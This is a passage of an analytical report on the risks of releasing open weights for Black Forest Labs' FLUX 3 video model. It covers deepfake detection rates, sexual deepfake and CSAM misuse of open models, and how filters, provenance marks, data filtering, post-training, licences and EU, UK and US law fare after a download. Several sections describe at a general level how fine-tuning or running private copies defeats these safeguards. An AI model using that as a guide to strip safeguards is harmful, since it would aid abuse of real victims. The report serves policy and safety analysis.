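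The evidence is better on whether viewers would notice. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people judged 18 real and 18 generated clips. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 79% of the image-to-video clips as generated, but only 43% of the text-to-video clips. The generated clips came from three generators of different quality, Google's Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE, so the gap may have more to do with the generators than with the methods.

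*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) studies a use closer to political disinformation. Twenty reviewers watched real and generated videos of crises and labelled each one real, generated or uncertain. They labelled 34% of the generated videos as real. They also labelled 23% of the real videos as generated, which suggests people could dismiss authentic footage of a disaster or an attack as fake.

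In the same experiment, reviewers recognized 68.6% of the videos from four open-source generators, but only 52.9% of those from five closed ones. They recognized 40.7% of the videos from Seedance 2.0, which did about as well as FLUX 3 in Black Forest Labs' own tests. An open model of that quality would probably fool more people than the open models in the experiment did.

Detection software had particular trouble with videos made from pictures. AI models that researchers had fine-tuned to detect generated video caught 70.5% of text-to-video clips on average. They caught 42.7% of clips made from a given first frame and 28.3% of clips made from both a first and a last frame, which FLUX 3 Video also accepts as inputs.

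None of these experiments used deepfakes of people the viewers knew. A victim's friends might notice a wrong gesture or voice, while strangers scrolling past on a phone might notice less than the reviewers did.

### The dispute over added risk

People who favour releasing FLUX 3 Dev can point out that abusers already have a comparable open model in MiniMax H3. They can argue that another of the same quality would change little and would give researchers a system whose internals they can study.

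The data on existing models partly support this. Open weights don't automatically make a model popular with abusers. People rarely base sexual variants on Mochi 1, for example, although they often base other variants on it. Abuse concentrates on a few models with many variants and guides, and FLUX 3 Dev might never become one of them.

Flux image models, however, already have a large community of people who fine-tune them, and the 4chan study shows that some of them do so to make sexual deepfakes. Existing fine-tuned versions probably wouldn't work with a new video model, but the people who made them could use their experience to fine-tune it. Black Forest Labs therefore has more reason than an unknown developer to expect abusers to try its model.

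The argument about existing models also weakens the case for the research benefits. If H3 makes FLUX 3 Dev nearly irrelevant to abusers, then FLUX 3 Dev is also less valuable to many researchers, for the same reason. Both detection studies used closed generators alongside open ones, so such research doesn't depend on open weights. Open weights would let outsiders examine FLUX 3 itself, including how Black Forest Labs' training method and safeguards perform in a large model.

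Critics of open releases argue that better speech, longer clips and closer likenesses would make the abuse more widespread. Most of the videos in the 4chan study last between five and eight seconds, while FLUX 3 Video can generate 20-second clips. The IWF's analysts have already seen abuse films with several scenes and synthetic voices of children. They report that many offenders use complex workflows that can take months to master. A model that generates several shots with speech in one go could save them much of that work. H3 may already save them some of it, so the additional effect of FLUX 3 Dev is hard to estimate.

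A video model's hardware requirements could affect how widely it is misused as much as its quality does. Cui and colleagues note that Wan 2.1 needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, three times as much as SDXL, so many users can't run it. If Black Forest Labs made a video model small enough for an ordinary gaming card, as it did with Klein for images, more people could misuse it, even if its clips were no better than H3's.

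Kamachee and colleagues argue that precautions can still help once other models are available, rejecting what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They compare deepfakes to film and music piracy, where removing links to pirated content from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find it. Small obstacles may work especially well against deepfakes because many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. The comparison is a good argument for moderating platforms and making new models harder to misuse, but a weaker one for withholding FLUX 3 Dev, because H3 would remain just as easy to find.

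The clearest evidence is that a release cannot be undone. Almost all the explicitly sexual variants that Cui and colleagues found were on a single archive site, and 63% of those had disappeared from their original platform at least once but were still available. If FLUX 3 Dev only matches H3, releasing it may add little to the abuse, but if Black Forest Labs underestimates how useful it is to abusers, the company will not be able to withdraw the model.

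## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Most of the safeguards for FLUX 3 Video run on servers and would not come with FLUX 3 Dev. Black Forest Labs can build some resistance to abuse into the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can weaken it. Licences, hosting rules and laws still apply after a download, though mainly to identifiable people and companies.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | On a downloaded copy |
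|---|---|---|
| Checks on prompts and uploads | Server | Work only if the user runs them |
| Filters on finished clips | Server | Work only if the user runs them |
| Account records, bans and reports | Server | Absent |
| Provenance marks | Usually added after generation | Present only if the user adds them |
| Choice of training data | Weights | Still works, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Post-training against harmful output | Weights | Still works, but fine-tuning can weaken it |
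| Licence | Around the weights | Applies, but is hard to enforce |
| Hosting site's rules | Around the weights | Limit sharing, not private use |
| Law | Around the weights | Applies if authorities can find the person |

### Filters and accounts

A company that hosts a model can check each request at several points. Black Forest Labs filtered text prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images for FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], its 2025 image-editing model, according to NVIDIA's page for the model. An outside company, Hive, supplied the filters for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. Customers could not adjust or remove those filters, though they could adjust some others, such as the one for gore.

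A prompt filter can miss a harmful request phrased in harmless words. A filter on the finished clip avoids that problem, but it has to judge 480 frames and the sound for a 20-second clip from FLUX 3 Video. Stability AI also compares files with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse material. This can catch someone who uploads a known picture, but not a newly generated video, because nobody has recorded its fingerprint.

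Even an accurate filter raises many false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers generate 1,000,000 clips and 1,000 of them are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive clips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 950 abusive clips but also flag 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. If the company cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% without missing more abuse, about 49% of the flags would be right.

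The server's filter doesn't check clips made on privately run copies of the model. If half of the 1,000 abusive clips came from private copies, the filter would stop 475 of the 500 made on the server, and 525 would get through, compared with 50 if all 1,000 were made on the server. Improving the filter could stop at most 25 more.

When filters miss misuse, a hosting company can still look for patterns across an account's many requests and ban the customer. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) says the company does both and has a reporting relationship with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline. A hosting company can also fix a faulty filter for every customer at once. These safeguards work only if the company is willing to act, as the Grok episode showed.

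Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open-weight models too, and these help businesses that want to offer a FLUX model responsibly. NVIDIA's page for one of these models, *FLUX.2 klein 4B*, recommends filters, abuse monitoring and access controls, and points developers to NVIDIA's own filtering software. Black Forest Labs says that such standard moderation can eliminate "most, if not all" of the remaining weaknesses for NCII and CSAM. That may be true on a well-run website, but anyone running a private copy can turn the moderation off.

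### Provenance marks

Provenance marks help platforms and viewers recognize a generated clip after someone has shared it, but they don't prevent anyone from making it. One kind is metadata, information attached to the file about where it came from. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a widely used standard for this metadata. Another kind is a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound.

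Black Forest Labs attaches metadata to the output of its hosted services. With its open weights, it supplies only links to C2PA so that other developers can add the metadata themselves. A developer could instead train a model to watermark everything it generates. The watermarking would then be part of the released weights, though fine-tuning might still damage it.

Metadata can get lost in ordinary sharing, and the European Commission found that no single marking technique meets the EU's legal standard, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The Commission therefore expects companies to combine several. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that, for video with sound, a draft of the EU's code of practice called for compatible marks in both the picture and the soundtrack, so that the picture would still be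 identifiable if somebody replaced the soundtrack. No combination of marks solves the problem of unmarked private copies. Viewers who learn to trust marks may even take an unmarked deepfake for a genuine recording.

### Choosing the training data

A model trained without sexual material can't depict it well until someone trains it further on such material. Filtering the training data is therefore a natural precaution for open weights, since nobody can turn it off with a setting. Black Forest Labs says it filters out several categories of nude and pornographic material, as well as known child sexual abuse material. For the latter, it works with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). According to the IWF's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025), the company joined in March 2025, and members get access to the IWF's detection tools.

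The company has disclosed much less about FLUX 3. EU law requires a summary of a model's training data. Black Forest Labs' summary, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), describes the videos as "safety-filtered". It reports more than a million hours of video, but not what the company removed or how much the filters missed.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines a proposal to remove pictures of children from the training data of image models, so that a model can't combine what it has learned about children and about sex. Of the more than 20 automated detection methods tested, the best found 94% of such pictures, which would leave millions of them in a dataset of billions.

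The researchers then trained image models on filtered data and measured whether people could still generate forbidden content. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Filtering gave limited protection when users could only send prompts and none when they could fine-tune the weights. Fine-tuning could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. Filtering also made it harder to generate other subjects, such as playgrounds or young women.

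Creţu and colleagues suggest that altering an open-weight model for abuse should take about as much effort as training a new one, a demanding standard that existing models fall far short of. An earlier research team removed people from a model's training data, and the resulting model produced no people, but the team tested it only with prompts, not with fine-tuning. A video model that can't generate people would be useless to most of Black Forest Labs' customers.

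The history of Stable Diffusion looks more encouraging at first. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2, after doing little about it for version 1. It did not say what it did for the later SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted what Civitai users made with each:

| Model | Search hits for sexual content | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per non-sexual one |
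|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1. But the ratios imply that it also had about 80 times fewer non-sexual variants, roughly 930 against 76,000, so the filter can't account for the whole drop in sexual ones. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and users' tastes may have contributed. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because of the filter, so filtering may also have caused part of its general unpopularity.

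These results are compatible with those of Creţu and colleagues, who asked whether a determined person can get around a filter. The Civitai figures concern how many people bother to do so, and in 2022 few had reason to because version 1 was still available. People who wanted to abuse a well-filtered FLUX 3 Dev might likewise use MiniMax H3 instead.

A developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence by itself. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered all the training data for Wan 2.1, which later became the leading open model for sexual videos.

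### Post-training and the Cinder evaluations

After the main training, a developer can train the model further to suppress certain outputs. The effects of this post-training are part of the weights. Black Forest Labs says it puts its image models through several rounds of post-training, covering both text prompts and attempts to turn an uploaded photograph into NCII or CSAM.

Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test its five open-weight FLUX.2 models before their release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some disguised or combined with pictures, and human reviewers judged the results. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight image models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Post-training had removed 77–98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions. The smaller [klein] models, which the company expects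 people to run at home most often, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

Black Forest Labs commissioned the evaluation, published the results itself and reported them relative to the worst model. Even so, a tenfold difference over thousands of prompts is good evidence that post-training makes casual abuse harder. But the test covered the models as released, and the company acknowledges that it "could not directly measure" resistance to fine-tuning. It expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an abuser needs. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it on FLUX.2.

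Research on other image models gives mixed results. Kamachee and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a few examples can partly undo most current methods for removing a capability. One 2025 method withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content and still let the model learn from harmless pictures. That is a real obstacle to a hobbyist, though someone can train for longer. Most of this research is on still images, and the methods are less proven on video.

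For FLUX 3 Video, Black Forest Labs says it applies "multiple layers of mitigation before, during, and after release". It also had Cinder evaluate the model before release, across all its input and output types, for risks including NCII and CSAM. It gave no results in the August announcement, and there was no sign of any by early December 2026. The FLUX.2 figures can't replace them, because a video model can also reveal a body through movement or add a person's voice.

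An evaluation of FLUX 3 Dev would have to include fine-tuning to be very informative about its release. Kamachee and colleagues checked ten developers of open video models, the main predecessors of FLUX 3 Dev, and none reported such a test. None reported post-training against sexual content either, and only two mentioned filtering their data. By comparison, Black Forest Labs has been unusually open about its image models. Releasing the video model through an API first also gives the company an advantage, because it can study real misuse and retrain the model before publishing the weights.

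### Licences, model cards and hosting sites

Black Forest Labs' handling of its image models is the best guide to the terms for open video weights. Its licence for one of the smaller FLUX.2 models, *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md*, allows use only if the user maintains filters against unlawful or infringing content. Filtering is therefore a legal duty even on a private computer, but the company can't see whether a private user complies.

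The 4-billion-parameter version is under the looser Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no such condition. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein 4B*, the model card that accompanies the download, prohibits making NCII but also says that nothing in the card restricts the licence, so its list of forbidden uses is closer to a request than a contract term.

Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), revised on the day FLUX 3 Video went on sale, is broader. Its stated scope is everyone who uses a FLUX model, even an altered one. It prohibits CSAM and NCII, realistic sexual or misleading depictions of real people without their documented consent, content likely to mislead voters, and tampering with provenance marks. The company's ability to enforce it against someone who received a model under Apache 2.0 is doubtful.

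FLUX 3 Image Klein came out under a new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, so the terms for FLUX 3 Dev may differ from all of these. Black Forest Labs released Klein with a base version meant for fine-tuning, which artists and businesses want, and popular training tools supported it from the first day. The company is therefore unlikely to make its open models hard to fine-tune in general, so any resistance to fine-tuning would have to be specific to abusive material.

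Licences that prohibit abuse have had little visible effect on video models. Five of the ten developers in Kamachee and colleagues' survey had such a licence, including the developers of Stable Video Diffusion and HunyuanVideo, two of the models most associated with sexual content. A licence is more useful against an identifiable business, or as grounds for asking a website to remove something. Black Forest Labs says it looks for misuse among people who work with its open models and sends removal requests.

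Hosting sites can remove abusive variants, but they still have many models to check. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with NCII and CSAM and found over 29,000 models. A suggestive name doesn't prove that a model is made for abuse, but 29,000 is far too many for occasional manual checks.

### What the law requires of developers

The EU has the most far-reaching rules for developers. An amendment to its AI Act, in the official text on EUR-Lex, has banned certain systems for making NCII and CSAM since 2 December 2026. A company may not put a system on the EU market if making such material is its purpose. It also may not do so if three conditions hold together:

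- such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result;
- getting it requires no "significant technical modification";
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it.

The ban on NCII covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented.

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from its prohibitions or its marking duties. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the explanatory part of the amendment, in which lawmakers list data cleaning, refusal training and filters among possible safeguards. Corrective measures after a release, they write, should be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system, and they mention open-source releases as an example. A developer that can't recall its weights may therefore have to do less after release, which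 makes its precautions beforehand more important.

The ban is only days old, and courts have had no time to settle two questions that matter for FLUX 3 Dev. The first is whether the ban, which applies to AI systems, covers weights released alone. A bare file of weights may count only as a model, which becomes a system once someone adds software for using it. Black Forest Labs published Klein with such software and a demonstration interface, so it could hardly rely on that distinction. The second question is whether fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification". If it is, a developer is responsible mainly for what the model does as released. If light fine-tuning doesn't count, the developer needs safeguards that withstand it, and no one has shown that such safeguards work reliably. Switching off a separate filter seems too minor to count, so supplying one with the weights would probably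 not be enough.

The marking duty requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explained that it has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and since 2 December to older ones. Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 reached the EU market on 16 July, so its video service probably qualified for the later deadline. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty applies to systems rather than models, though the Commission encourages model developers to build marking in. A company that offers a video app based on FLUX 3 Dev would therefore have to mark the clips. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code to help companies comply.

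Separate EU duties apply to general-purpose models, which can include text-to-video models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers who release their weights are exempt from some of these duties if they use a free and open-source licence and don't monetize the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A non-commercial licence like that of FLUX.2 [dev] would probably not qualify.

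Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed for generating CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. As introduced, the offence would cover someone who fine-tunes a video model to generate CSAM or shares the resulting model, but not the developer of a general-purpose model that others misuse. The final wording and starting date may differ.

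### What the law requires of hosts and users

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law places no duty on model developers, so it needs no exemption for open models. It also doesn't clearly oblige a site like Hugging Face to remove a model, since a file of weights is not itself an intimate image.

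EU law binds some users as well. The new ban covers professional users who deliberately make NCII or CSAM with any AI system, even one with good safeguards. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. But the AI Act's term for a user with legal duties, "deployer", excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager at home who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate would therefore fall under national criminal law instead.

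The law on synthetic sexual imagery varies between countries. In England and Wales, making or possessing realistic synthetic CSAM was illegal long before video generators existed, and sharing sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent is also an offence. In 2026, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to add AI-generated abuse material to the offences that every member state must punish, though the agreement still needed formal adoption, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*. None of these offences depends on whether the person used an API or a downloaded model, but the police can ask a company for records only if the person used an API.
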